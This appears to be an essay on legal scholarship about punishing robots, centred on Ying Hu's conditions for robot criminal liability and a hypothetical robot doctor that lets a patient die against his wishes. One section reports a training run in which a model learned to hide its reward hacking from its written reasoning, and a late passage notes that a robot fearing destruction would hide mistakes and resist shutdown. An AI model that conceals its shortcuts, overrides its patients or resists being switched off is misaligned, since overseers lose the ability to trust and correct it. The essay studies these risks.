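# What punishing a robot would mean in Ying Hu's "Robot Criminals"

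## Which robots does Hu think could be punished, and for what?

When someone is criminally liable for an offence, a court can convict them and the state can punish them. Criminal law developed to deal with human offenders, but many legal systems later extended it to corporations, which a court can fine but not imprison. Since the early 2010s, legal scholars have argued about whether to extend it to robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When a machine injures someone, the obvious people to blame are those who built, trained or owned it, but scholars disagree about whether a court could also convict the machine. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral thesis on this literature, Giannini divides the participants into expansionists, who would accept such convictions, moderates, who would adjust existing law without changing its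 foundations, and skeptics.

Ying Hu, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argued in *Robot Criminals* (University of Michigan Journal of Law Reform, 2019) that a robot could be criminally liable if it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Hu thinks labelling such a robot a criminal would publicly condemn the wrong and ease victims' emotional harm, and might sometimes help investigators find the people at fault. Those people would remain liable for their own part. Hu restates the thesis in nearly the same words in a later chapter, *Robot Criminal Liability* (2024).

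As Giannini recounts, Hu objects that Gabriel Hallevy, the leading expansionist, never describes in detail the type of robot that courts should convict, and seems to assume that extending criminal liability from corporations to robots needs little justification. Hu also criticizes the skeptics Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend for considering only existing robots. Hu concedes that an argument about future robots is partly speculative, but sees it as a way to identify what should count in deciding whether to punish robots, before technology makes that decision pressing.

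Five aims of punishment recur in this debate. Retribution is punishment the wrongdoer deserves, whether or not any further good comes of it. Deterrence discourages offences through the threat of a penalty. When the offender is a robot, the threat might deter that robot or other robots (direct deterrence), or the manufacturers, trainers, owners and users who stand to lose something when a court sanctions the robot (indirect deterrence). Censure, which lawyers also call the expressive function of criminal law, is the public statement that an act was wrong, which a court makes by convicting and punishing the offender. Rehabilitation changes offenders so that they stop offending, and incapacitation takes away their opportunity to offend. Hallevy applies these last two aims literally to machines, with more machine learning as rehabilitation and incapacitation as the last resort for systems that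 learning fails to correct.

### Three conditions for a smart robot

Hu calls a robot "smart" only if its algorithms can make nontrivial moral decisions, it can communicate those decisions to humans, and it has permission to act on its surroundings without immediate human supervision.

Hu defines a moral decision as a choice between courses of action that ordinary members of society might consider right or wrong, and calls the software that makes such choices moral algorithms. Hu makes moral decisions a condition of punishment because without one there is nothing to censure. When a robot mower cuts someone's foot because a sensor failed, nobody can point to a choice that it should have made differently. But a driverless car whose software ranks the safety of its passengers against that of pedestrians makes a choice that people could condemn.

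Giannini sets out the ways of building moral algorithms that Hu considers. Under a strict rule-based approach, programmers write every moral rule in advance, and the robot can neither learn new ones nor decide cases where the ethics are uncertain. A softer version gives the robot high-level rules and examples of their application, from which it derives principles for new cases. Under a utility-maximization approach, the robot learns moral rules by trial and error. The choice affects how directly a bad decision can be traced to a person. Under strict rules, somebody wrote the rule that produced the harm. But a robot that has generalized from examples may apply a principle that nobody wrote down. The people behind its decision then include its manufacturer and the robot trainers whose examples and feedback taught it its norms.

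Under the communication condition, the robot must be able to tell humans what it decided, which alternatives it had and how much weight it gave to each. Hu argues that otherwise nobody could tell whether the robot had done wrong. Suppose a self-driving car swerves and hits a cyclist. It may have swerved to spare a child, or it may have mistaken a shadow for a wall. Only the first case involves a moral decision, but a bystander couldn't tell the two apart.

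Hu requires that the robot act without immediate supervision, because a human who was watching the robot and could stop it would be the proper target of blame. Every smart robot has human makers, but it can still meet this requirement if no human is overseeing it when it acts.

Hu's conditions concern what a robot can do and what people can find out about it, so an engineer could in principle test for them. They do not include consciousness, feeling or free will.

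### The robot doctor

*Robot Criminal Liability Revisited* (Hu 2018), a book chapter published the year before the article, opens with a case that illustrates the conditions. A robot doctor weighs the costs and benefits of medical procedures to maximize the benefit of its patients. It deliberately withholds resuscitation from John, a dying patient, against his wishes and his family's. It calculates that resuscitation would give John a 0.1% chance of living another week, in great pain, whereas his organs could save at least three people if he dies. John's family are furious, and Hu asks whether they have grounds to accuse the doctor of criminal negligence or even murder.

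A 0.1% chance of one more week is worth, on average, about ten minutes of life, while the alternative is to save three lives. A system that only adds up benefits will always reach the robot's answer. But most people would say that John's refusal to be given up on should count for something, and that a doctor at his bedside should not be calculating the value of his organs. So the robot has made a moral decision by Hu's definition, whichever answer is right.

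The case also meets the communication condition if the robot can give the family the reasoning Hu gives the reader about the two options, the odds, the pain and the three recipients. Without that explanation, the family would see only a machine standing idle beside a dying man, and could not tell whether it had made a decision or lost power. No clinician in the story approves the decision. If a consultant had been in the room and allowed it, the family's complaint would be against the consultant.

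Negligence fits this case less well than the other charge Hu mentions. A negligent doctor overlooks something or takes too little care, whereas this robot considered the matter and made a choice. Because nothing malfunctioned, it may also be hard to find a careless human behind the result. One of Hu's main reasons for wanting to hold the robot liable is that a serious wrong can occur with no person sufficiently at fault.

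Courts usually reason by analogy when faced with something new, and Hu considers four analogies for a robot: a product, an animal, a corporation and a human. The first two direct attention to the people responsible for the robot, because a product has a maker and an animal has a keeper. Few people would accept the likeness between machines and humans that the human analogy assumes. The corporate analogy is the most useful to Hu because a corporation can already be an offender in law without being a human being, and the 2019 article relies on it heavily.

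### How AI systems of 2026 compare

In 2019 Hu expected technological advances to bring the decision about robot liability closer. The AI systems of 2026 go a long way towards meeting the three conditions. They carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, make choices that ordinary people would call right or wrong, and can explain those choices in fluent prose. But the explanations may not give the reasons that actually drove the choices. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task) rose by 26%, while talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%.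 The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to mention its hacks less. The small run doesn't show how often this happens in the systems that people use, but it does establish that training can make a system's account of its conduct diverge from what it did. A robot doctor trained into that habit might tell John's family about his pain and leave out the organs, which would meet Hu's communication condition as worded but defeat its purpose.

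### Whether a smart robot can do wrong

Even if a robot meets all three conditions, a critic can still argue that it does nothing wrong, because it does not really act, does not understand, or does not decide for itself. Hu answers each objection, largely with theories that philosophers developed for corporations.

Action is usually thought to require intention, and intention to require a mind. Hu borrows a less demanding definition from the philosopher Peter French, who holds that an agent acts intentionally if it has a reason for the act and that reason causes it. A corporation qualifies because it has policies, an internal structure for making decisions, and acts that follow from both. A smart robot has goals and policies in its moral algorithms, which represent its trainers' views, and when it acts on them it acts intentionally in French's sense. Giannini replies that this misses a large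 part of the debate. Many criminal lawyers treat voluntary conduct, the link between a mind and the body it moves, as a separate requirement that has little to do with intention. The analogy also leaves out the fact that the people inside a corporation's decision structure understand its policies, while a robot's decision structure is entirely software.

One objection is that robots cannot understand that an act is wrong. Hu responds that people who know society's moral values train the moral algorithms, and that robots guided by these algorithms are members of the moral community. This is the weakest of Hu's answers, because it explains how a robot's decisions could come to match a society's values, while the objection is that a robot could match those values without understanding them.

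One objection is that a robot lacks autonomy because its principles come from its engineers and so are not its own. Hu traces this objection to Immanuel Kant's idea that a moral agent must be the author of its own desires, and instead proposes a test that Christian List and Philip Pettit devised for groups. On their view, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between good and bad or right and wrong, can understand and obtain the information relevant to the choice, and has the control needed to choose between the options. The robot doctor faces such a choice and has the medical facts. As for control, Hu argues that a smart robot has a kind of autonomy because it applies the norms it has learned to situations that its teachers never covered.

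Hu acknowledges that robots look far more plausible as moral agents on a less human-centered account of agency, and a reader who keeps Kant's requirement has little reason to agree with Hu. But that reader would have to explain how corporations can commit crimes, since a corporation is not the author of its desires in Kant's sense either. The understanding requirement seems the harder one for robots to meet, because they lack the human members who do the understanding in List and Pettit's groups.

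### A criminal code for robots

Hu would punish smart robots for breaching a criminal code written for them. Giannini reports two reasons for keeping this code separate from the human one. Society may have grounds to hold robots to a higher moral standard than people, and robots may raise moral questions that no human has faced, because they can act in ways that are physically impossible for humans.

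Hu illustrates the higher standard with failures to act. In most of the United States, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown commits no crime, because criminal law there punishes an omission only where there is a legal duty to act. Parents have such a duty towards their children, and doctors towards their patients. Hu suggests that smart robots could also be liable for omissions that break no existing duty. This extension would be needed to punish a delivery robot that rolled past the drowning stranger, but not in John's case, because a doctor already owes him care. Two of the usual reasons for sparing human bystanders, that rescue can be dangerous and that a general duty to help would intrude on people's lives, are weaker for a machine.

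Giannini objects that this departs from the principle of culpability, under which the law punishes only those who are at fault. The objection seems overstated, because Germany and France already make it an offence for ordinary people to withhold help in an emergency, and both still require fault. A wider duty changes what counts as a wrong, but a court could still ask whether the robot was to blame.

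Hu expects the code to set minimum moral standards that society decides on collectively, rather than leaving each manufacturer to choose its own. The code would also give courts a legal basis for convicting manufacturers and trainers who fail in their duty to prevent a robot from breaking it. A robot that broke the code would face one of four sanctions, ranging from a fine to physical destruction.

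The code's content is much less settled than the case for having one. Giannini points out that Hu does not explain how to deal with the new moral questions that partly justify the code. Giannini also sees a tension with the duty on manufacturers and trainers: if robots can behave in ways that humans cannot conceive, it is hard to see how the law could fairly punish humans for failing to prevent the behavior. Older moral questions are open too. For example, before the robot doctor met a patient, its trainers would need to know whether the code puts a dying man's wishes above three other people's lives, and at what odds of survival, if any, the answer changes.

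## Can anything done to a robot count as punishment?

The last objection Hu answers in *Robot Criminals* is that robots are not susceptible to punishment. On this view, even if a court convicted the robot doctor of wrongfully letting John die, no sentence would punish it, because a robot feels no pain, owns no money and would lose no years of its life if it were locked up. The objection allows that a court could damage the robot or take it from its owner, but holds that this would not punish the robot any more than crushing a car punishes the car.

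### Hart's definition

Hu replies with the definition of punishment that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed, as Giannini recounts. Ryan Abbott, a legal scholar who thinks that punishing AI would be coherent but unwise, uses it too. For Hart, a standard case of legal punishment meets five conditions:

- It involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
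- It responds to an offence against legal rules.
- It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
- Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
- The authority that imposes it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

Hu argues that every condition except unpleasantness is easy to meet. Once a legislature enacts a criminal code for robots, a robot that breaks the code commits an offence against legal rules, and a court that convicts the robot treats it as the offender. The court belongs to the legal system that enacted the code, and its officials, or engineers acting on their orders, carry out the sentence. Meeting these conditions doesn't depend on what the robot feels, but it does require that a robot can be an offender, which Hu has already argued on other grounds.

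Hu proposes that a measure meets the unpleasantness condition if members of the community generally regard it as unpleasant, so the robot's own reaction makes no difference.

### Unpleasant to whom?

Hart's wording supports Hu up to a point. Someone who sleeps rough might smash a shop window in December to spend a few weeks in a warm cell. If the judge jails them, the sentence is still a punishment, even though they welcome it. So the condition cannot require that the particular offender dislike what happens.

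But that case has a narrower explanation. People normally consider prison unpleasant because most prisoners dislike it, and the rough sleeper is an exception. Robots show no such pattern. If no robot has ever minded being switched off, a robot that does not mind is typical. On this reading, "normally" allows for unusual offenders, but not for a whole class of offenders that can't find anything unpleasant.

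Hu's broader reading avoids this problem, but then the unpleasantness condition excludes very little. Until 1846, English law had a rule called deodand, under which the Crown could claim a cart or a horse that had caused someone's death. If Parliament had also declared the cart an offender, confiscating it would have met Hu's version of all five conditions, since people generally regard confiscation as unpleasant. Yet few would say that the Crown had punished the cart. Hu can reply that Parliament would have been wrong to call the cart an offender, because a cart makes no moral decisions. That is a good reply, but it relies on the earlier conditions for a smart robot and hardly at all on the unpleasantness condition.

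On a third reading, anything that sets back the offender's interests would count, whether or not the offender feels it. The robot doctor's algorithms aim to maximize the benefit of its patients, and a court that bars it from the ward frustrates that aim. Philosophers disagree about whether something without feelings can have interests. Philippa Foot held that even a plant can do well or badly by the standards of its own form of life, while Joel Feinberg thought that interests require desires and at least some awareness. Foot was writing about living things, so her view would have to be extended to cover a machine whose functions people chose for their own purposes. Hu's answer does not need that extension, which is an advantage, but it also gives no reason to think that the sentence is bad for the robot.

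What the community regards as unpleasant is partly an empirical question. In a pilot study, Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them accordingly, but that punishing a machine leaves people less satisfied that justice has been done than punishing a human does. They attribute this to machines being incapable of experiencing punishment. The finding suggests that ordinary people care about the offender's experience, which Hu's version of the test leaves out. It doesn't refute Hu, because people could regard destruction as an unpleasant measure while doubting that a robot experiences it.

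### Four sentences for the robot doctor

Giannini observes that Hu is one of the few legal scholars to describe what punishing an AI system might involve in practice. Hu lists four sanctions, each with a human counterpart, and would let courts combine them. The table shows how they would apply to the robot doctor, assuming that a hospital owns it.

| Sanction | Human counterpart | Who bears the loss | Nearest measure outside criminal law |
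|---|---|---|---|
| Physically destroying the robot | Death sentence | The hospital | Scrapping a dangerous device |
| Destroying or rewriting its moral algorithms | Hospital order | Whoever pays for new software, probably the manufacturer | Repair or recall |
| Preventing anyone from using it | Prison sentence | The hospital and its patients | Safety suspension |
| A fine paid from an insurance fund | Fine | Whoever pays into the fund | Civil damages |

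Destroying the robot would do little to prevent another death like John's, because the software that weighed his life against the use of his organs could keep running elsewhere. The hospital, which may have done nothing wrong, would need a replacement and might well buy the same model.

Rewriting the robot's moral algorithms would change the decision itself. Engineers could give more weight to a patient's wish to live, or stop the robot from counting the organs of anyone in its care. The next patient in John's position would then have a better chance of being resuscitated. But a manufacturer could make the same changes in a recall, and after a scandal like this one it would probably do so before the verdict, perhaps even before the trial.

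It is also doubtful whether a hospital order is a punishment. In England and Wales, a judge makes one when an offender has a mental disorder and hospital treatment is the most suitable way to deal with the case. The judge cannot add a prison sentence or a fine for the same offence. To punish as well as treat, the judge has to use a different order, which combines a prison sentence with a direction to hospital. Hu therefore compares the most useful of the four sanctions to an alternative to punishment in English law. The comparison also fits this robot badly, because nothing in it had malfunctioned. Hu might do better to drop it. If a state forcibly rewrote a healthy adult's values, most people would regard that as worse than prison, so rewriting is clearly unpleasant enough by Hu's own test.

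A ban on using the robot is only superficially like prison. A human prisoner ages and misses family, but a robot doctor kept in a storeroom for three years comes out with the same software. The ban hurts the patients the robot would have treated more than it hurts the robot. Human doctors can also be banned from practising without a criminal trial. In Britain, medical tribunals suspend doctors to protect the public, not to punish them, though a suspension can feel like punishment.

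The length of the ban would show whether it was a punishment or a safety measure. A safety suspension should end once engineers have shown that the robot is safe, whereas a three-year sentence would run for three years even if they fixed the software on the first day. This distinguishes punishing the robot from making it safe, but it does not help Hu much, because a safe robot doctor would be idle for most of the sentence while patients waited.

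The fine creates a problem for Hart's condition that punishment fall on the offender, which Hu considers easy to meet. The robot has no money, so an insurance fund pays, and the loss falls on the fund's contributors, most of whom will have had nothing to do with John. Hart classed punishing some members of a group for what others did as a non-standard case. Hu could avoid this problem if the law made the fund the robot's own property, as a company's bank balance belongs to the company and not to its shareholders. Without such a rule, the fine looks more like a levy on the industry. It also differs from damages because it would normally go to the state, while damages would go to John's family.

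A regulator, a civil court or the manufacturer could bring about nearly every physical effect on Hu's list. A criminal court would add a finding that the robot did wrong, and would impose the measure because of that wrong. This is enough to distinguish punishment from repair in Hart's terms, just as a fine differs from a tax of the same amount because it is imposed for an offence. The distinction also fits Hu's wider argument, in which labelling the robot a criminal matters more than what happens to it afterwards.

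### Reprogramming and shutdown without a crime

In *Remedies for Robots*, the American legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2019) propose two of the same measures without using criminal law. They discuss what courts should order in civil cases after a robot causes harm. They oppose punishing robots for its own sake, and compare it to kicking a puppy that can't understand why it is being hurt. The comparison understates their case, because a puppy can at least feel the kick. But they would let courts "reeducate" robots through injunctions and, in rare cases, impose a "robot death penalty".

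Lemley and Casey's account of reeducation shows how hard Hu's second sanction would be to carry out. A robot cannot obey a court order written in ordinary language, so any order about its behavior is in practice an order to redesign a product. In the United States, a judge must describe the required conduct in reasonable detail and can't just order a defendant to obey the law. Their example is an order that a car stop whenever the likelihood that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2%. If a judge sentenced the robot doctor, an order to "respect patients' wishes" would be too vague, but a precise order might have to state the chance of survival below which the robot may refuse resuscitation. John's chance of living another week was 0.1%, so the judge would have to decide whether that was below the threshold.

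As a compromise, Lemley and Casey suggest that courts order the company to achieve a result and leave the coding to the company. They would also allow time for testing, since rushed code is often bad. Unlike older products, robots that customers already own can receive a software update. But customers who had no part in the case may find that their robot suddenly behaves differently or stops working. Lemley and Casey therefore think such orders may raise concerns about due process, the right to a fair procedure before a court takes away someone's property.

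Lemley and Casey reserve the death penalty for a robot that keeps causing unjustified harm that nobody can stop, either because nobody understands how the robot works or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. Courts already order the killing of pets that repeatedly attack people. For robots, they want such orders to be rare, because a self-learning system's harmful and valuable behavior may come from the same source, and shutting the system down destroys both.

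Lemley and Casey would not destroy the robot doctor, because its reasons are plain and engineers could change how it weighs them. Their remedy depends on what the robot is likely to do next, so they have no reason to go further once the software is safe. A court applying a criminal code might still destroy the robot because what it did to John was so serious. But the court would have a reason to do so only if the robot can deserve its sentence or if the sentence does some good beyond making the robot safe.

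### Which robot would the court destroy?

A human offender has one body, but a robot's software can run in many machines at once. Suppose that 400 hospitals use the same robot doctor. If the offender is the machine at John's bedside, the court can destroy it, but the other 399 will make the same decision about a similar patient. If the offender is the program, the court has to erase every copy, and the other 399 hospitals lose robot doctors that have wronged nobody.

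Lemley and Casey choose the program, because they think it would make no logical sense to shut down one robot and leave others running the same code, except to retaliate against the particular machine that hurt you. So by shutting down a robot, they mean destroying all of its underlying code. That is reasonable as a safety measure but harder to defend as a punishment, because criminal law does not normally punish people for what they would have done in someone else's place. To justify it, a court would have to treat the 400 doctors as a single offender with 400 bodies.

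Hu's theory gives some support to that view. A smart robot can be blamed because of its moral algorithms, and in this example every machine has the same ones. This makes the comparisons with human penalties fit poorly. Hu likens crushing the robot at John's bedside to a death sentence, but the algorithms that made the decision would remain intact. Erasing those algorithms everywhere, which Hu likens to a hospital order, would leave only the offender's hardware.

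Learning makes the offender even harder to identify. Robots that learn separately diverge, so the robot doctor at John's hospital might come to weigh patients' wishes differently from the one across town. Other robots pool what they learn. Lemley and Casey call such groups "hive minds" and would shut down the whole fleet unless someone could find and isolate the faulty input.

They also point out that a robot's death penalty may be reversible as long as one copy of the code survives. Reversibility would be welcome if the conviction turned out to be a mistake, but it makes the sentence more like a suspension. For a self-learning robot that does harm, they suggest restoring an earlier version that worked and changing it so that it does not develop in the same way again. A robot doctor restored from a copy made before John's admission would have no record of him. It might be a good doctor, but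 it would be odd to call it the offender serving its sentence. If the manufacturer had published the software for anyone to download, no court could be sure of destroying every copy.

A legislature could settle much of this by defining the offender as the individual machine, the program, or the fleet. Company law does something similar when it treats a company as the same legal person even after all its staff and shareholders have changed. But the choice of definition would determine whether one hospital or 400 lost a robot doctor, and Hu's list of sanctions does not settle which definition to use.

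### Hallevy's translation of human penalties

Gabriel Hallevy takes a more literal approach in a *Washington Post* interview, reposted by Afflictor as *I Don't Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*. He argues that courts can adapt any human punishment to a corporation or a robot by asking what the punishment means. Imprisonment, for example, takes away freedom. A corporation's freedom is its legal capacity to do business, so a six-year sentence would bar it from doing business for six years. A robot's freedom is its ability to perform its useful daily tasks, so a prison sentence would ban it from performing them.

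Hallevy doubts that such a ban would be as effective for robots as prison is for humans, and suggests community service instead. A household robot that committed an offence might spend a few months helping in a library or cleaning the streets. The robot doctor could work unpaid shifts at a public clinic. This would at least benefit others, but no clinic should accept the robot until engineers have changed its algorithms. If no other option remained, Hallevy would shut the robot down, as the equivalent of the death penalty.

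Hallevy does not claim that the robot would suffer. Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?*, discussing Hallevy's work, says fifty lashes would mean nothing to an unfeeling machine. Hallevy thinks retribution and deterrence would be useless against the robot itself, and relies on rehabilitation and incapacitation because neither requires the robot to feel anything.

This avoids the objection about suffering, but makes punishment hard to tell apart from maintenance. Engineers already reprogram and disable faulty machines without accusing them of a crime. If punishment has no other aims, a conviction is just a slower and more expensive way to do the same thing. Hu's position is stronger here because Hu also wants punishment to include a public finding of wrongdoing. In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), Hallevy concedes that perhaps courts should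 not hold machines liable, but calls their liability an "odd" consequence that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

### Corporations feel nothing either

The best reply Hu could make is that criminal courts already punish corporations, which cannot suffer. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century lord chancellor of England, remarked that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". Fortune (2015) uses the remark in asking how anyone could discipline a machine that had committed a crime. Yet courts fine corporations, and lawyers call the fines punishment. Anyone who thinks only a being with feelings can be punished has to say either that these lawyers are wrong or that the court is really punishing the people behind the company.

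A critic could accept the second option. When a court fines a company, its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their bonuses, which they find unpleasant in the ordinary sense. These people are part of the company, and some of them can change what it does. A fine on a robot takes money from people outside it. The robot doctor has no shareholders or managers, only software, and the hospital that owns it is a separate party.

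That difference weakens the analogy but does not defeat it. Corporate fines also hurt small shareholders who could not have prevented the crime, yet courts still call the fine a punishment of the company. If the law can treat a company as the one that pays, it could do the same for a robot with its own fund. Hart also meant the five conditions to describe the standard case, so a sanction that meets one of them only loosely could still be a less central kind of punishment. The corporate reply is therefore enough to refute the claim that punishing a robot is a contradiction in terms.

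The fact that something done to a robot counts as punishment does not give anyone a reason to do it. Hart warned against the "definitional stop", which is using the definition of punishment to cut short an argument about whether a practice is justified. Someone who agrees with Hu that a three-year ban on the robot doctor would be a punishment can still ask why the hospital's patients should go without a doctor that engineers have already made safe.

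## Which aims of criminal law would punishing a robot serve?

Hu justifies punishing a robot like John's doctor as a way to express censure and give victims relief, and expects little from deterring robots. Hu treats desert mainly as a condition for punishment, so a court should punish a robot only if the robot can deserve blame.

### Condemning the act

By convicting a defendant over John's death, a court would declare on the community's behalf that the defendant had wronged him, which an award of damages or a recall would not do. If a careless programmer caused the death, the court could convict the programmer. Hu's argument matters most when no human is sufficiently at fault. The court would then have to acquit every human defendant, and the family might conclude that the community saw nothing wrong with how John died.

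American legal scholars have made a similar argument about corporations. Dan Kahan argued that a company that sacrifices its customers' safety for earnings implies that profit matters more than their lives, and that people see a conviction as the proper way to reject that valuation. Civil damages as large as a criminal fine can look like the price of continuing the conduct. Gregory Gilchrist argued that because the public already blames companies themselves, exempting them from criminal law would seem to place them above it, and people would respect the law less.

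Kahan's version suits the robot doctor well. The robot ranked John's last week of life below other people's lives, and a court could reject that ranking even if no person had chosen it. Gilchrist's version depends on how people see robots. If they blame the robot doctor as they blame an oil company after a spill, exempting it does similar harm to exempting the company. But if they see it as a defective device, exempting it does no more harm than exempting a lift that falls.

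Bodies other than criminal courts can also condemn an act. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, points to nominal damages, a token sum that a civil court awards to recognize that the defendant violated someone's rights. In 2017 the singer Taylor Swift won a symbolic dollar from a radio presenter who had groped her. An inquest or a public inquiry could likewise find that the robot doctor should have tried to resuscitate John, without putting it on trial. A conviction is a graver statement than either, and *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, by Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, accepts that it could have expressive benefits but rejects it because its drawbacks are too great. But the case for a conviction should count only the benefit it adds over the best alternative, which is smaller than the full value of condemning the act.

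Hu claims that labelling a robot a criminal censures its conduct, which raises the question of what sentencing it would add. Feinberg, who popularized the expressive theory of punishment, wondered whether a sufficiently solemn public ceremony could condemn offenders without making them suffer. One common answer is that words are easy to say, so a court shows that it is serious by imposing something the offender minds. A court can't do this to a robot that minds nothing.

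Sentencing a robot could still keep the court from undermining its own verdict. If the convicted robot doctor returned to the ward the next day with the same software, few people would take the condemnation seriously. Rewriting its moral algorithms would be enough to prevent this, and engineers would probably do that anyway. Destroying the robot or banning it for three years would add little to the censure the verdict already expresses.

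### Relief for victims

The claim that a conviction would relieve victims assumes that they feel wronged by the robot rather than merely unlucky. Hu's chief evidence is an experiment published in 2012 by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, which is also described in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient about military robots. Forty students each met Robovie, a humanoid robot that showed them around a room and chatted with them. They then played a game in which they could win $20 by finding seven items in a short time. The game was easy enough that everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five.

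Many students became visibly annoyed and argued with the robot, Robovie. Hidden experimenters controlled it, but 71% of the students believed it was operating on its own. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. Nobody held a vending machine accountable, while most considered a human fully accountable.

So people can blame a robot, and they hold it more accountable than a vending machine but less accountable than a person. But these students had lost only a small prize. Hu's argument also requires that people feel better once the robot is punished, and holding it accountable doesn't show that they would.

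Mulligan goes further than Hu and makes victims' satisfaction the main purpose of punishing robots. If a generous fund compensated injured pedestrians quickly and in full while the driver simply walked away, Mulligan expects that they would feel a nagging frustration, because money does not restore their standing in relation to the driver. When the driver is a machine, they may not be able to direct that frustration at someone else. Suppose a gardening robot learns to break ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes, no other robot of its kind does so, and its programmers cannot explain why. Mulligan thinks that "the robot" is the best answer to what caused the damage, and that anger at it is as rational as anger at a dog that bites the postman.

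Mulligan's preferred remedy is noxal surrender, an early medieval practice in which people gave the victim or the victim's family an animal or object that had caused serious damage or death. John's family would receive the robot doctor and could put it to work, or drag it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat. If losing the robot would burden its owner too much, Mulligan would accept a milder remedy, such as having someone examine the code for a way to avoid the harm in future.

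The psychological research that Mulligan cites is less encouraging. Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues found in 2008 that revenge can prolong people's distress, because punishing someone keeps them thinking about that person. Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues found in 2011 that revenge satisfies people when the offender recognizes that it is a response to the earlier wrong. A robot being hit with a baseball bat may not recognize this. Mulligan accepts that robots may be unable to acknowledge their wrongs in a way that people appreciate, and therefore wants an authority or the public to recognize the procedure formally. That is sensible, but it means that much of the relief comes from the verdict rather than from damaging the robot. John's family may well need a judge to tell them that the robot should have tried to save him, but it is much less clear that they need the robot to be punished.

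A theory based on satisfaction also doesn't require Hu's conditions for a smart robot. The gardening robot makes no moral decision and cannot explain itself, but the people whose windows it broke may be just as angry as a smart robot's victims. If relief were the only aim, a court would have to punish a robot whenever doing so would relieve victims' anger, even if the robot had made a defensible choice between two patients. Hu avoids this by requiring the robot to have breached a criminal code.

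### What the public wants from punishing AI

Later surveys give a better idea of how widespread the wish to punish machines is. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,315 US residents online. Each participant read about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either under supervision or autonomously. Participants then rated the offender on scales from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

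| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserving of punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Before reading the story, participants who were going to judge a machine had also rated what punishing it would accomplish, on a five-point scale centred on zero. On average, they doubted that punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), but thought that the machine could reform (+0.55). They still asked for some punishment a few minutes later. Lima and colleagues found similar results in a demographically representative sample of 244 people. Individual answers varied widely, and a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for machines at all.

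In the survey by Lima and colleagues, participants who thought that machines could reform wanted no more punishment than those who did not (r = −0.02), which counts against the researchers' suggestion that people may be after reform. Participants tended to want more punishment the more they believed it would deter (r = 0.34) or achieve retribution (r = 0.28). This helps Hu, because a recall would satisfy people who only wanted the machine fixed. The survey's questions about the purposes of punishment left out censure, the aim Hu relies on most. Some participants may have wanted to mark the act as wrong without expecting any effect on the machine.

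The same survey weakens the argument that people need a robot to blame when humans are available, because participants also wanted to punish others involved with the machine, such as its manufacturer and supervisor. Lima and colleagues leave open whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish the AI. An experiment on that question would test Mulligan's claim that victims cannot redirect their anger, and would matter more to Hu's argument than another survey of whom people blame.

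In *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?*, an earlier report on the survey, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) called the mismatch between the public's demand and its doubts a "punishment gap". They suggested that punishing machines might help victims to move on. But the same research by Carlsmith, which they cited, found that people more easily forget a wrongdoer who has not been punished. They also thought it could be enough for the public to believe that an AI was being punished, perhaps because its insurance premiums had gone up. That would be unlikely to comfort John's family for long, once they learned that someone other than the AI paid the premiums.

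Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims and the public remain unsatisfied whether a court punishes the AI or a human in its place. They describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program split a shared fund unfairly, and participants gave up some of their own money so that the computer would receive less. Because this cost them money, it is stronger evidence of a wish to punish than a survey answer. But the participants later recognized that money meant nothing to the computer, which suggests that the satisfaction of punishing a machine may fade once people think about it.

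Ungless and colleagues add that people may not see deleting software as harming it, and call for experiments that vary the severity of the harm. In a pilot study by Eng and Yam, punishing a machine left people less satisfied than punishing a human. These studies support Hu's assumption that many people blame machines and want to punish them. They give much weaker support to the claim that punishment would bring relief, and most participants were imagining harm to someone else.

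### Deterring robots

Hu gives little weight to direct deterrence because it would be simpler to program robots not to offend. To deter the robot doctor, engineers would have to make it try to avoid some penalty, teach it how likely a court is to impose that penalty, and have it weigh the risk against the benefit of offending. It would then let a patient die whenever the expected benefit exceeded the expected penalty. A robot with a rule against withholding treatment would not make that calculation.

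Programming a robot not to offend can be difficult too, particularly when it learns its principles from examples. But deterrence faces the same difficulty, since a robot that fears punishment still has to recognize which acts are offences. If engineers can teach it that, they can usually teach it to avoid those acts directly. They can penalize bad decisions during training, before any patient is at risk and without involving a court.

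Some scholars nevertheless want to give robots something to lose. Lima and colleagues take up a proposal by Jacob Turner, a lawyer who has written on regulating AI, to build "realistic interests" into machines. An autonomous taxi, for example, might keep part of each fare and lose its savings after an accident. Making a robot care about money is fairly harmless, but making it care about its own survival would be worse. A robot doctor that feared destruction would have a reason to hide its mistakes and to resist engineers who tried to switch it off.

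### Whether a robot can deserve punishment

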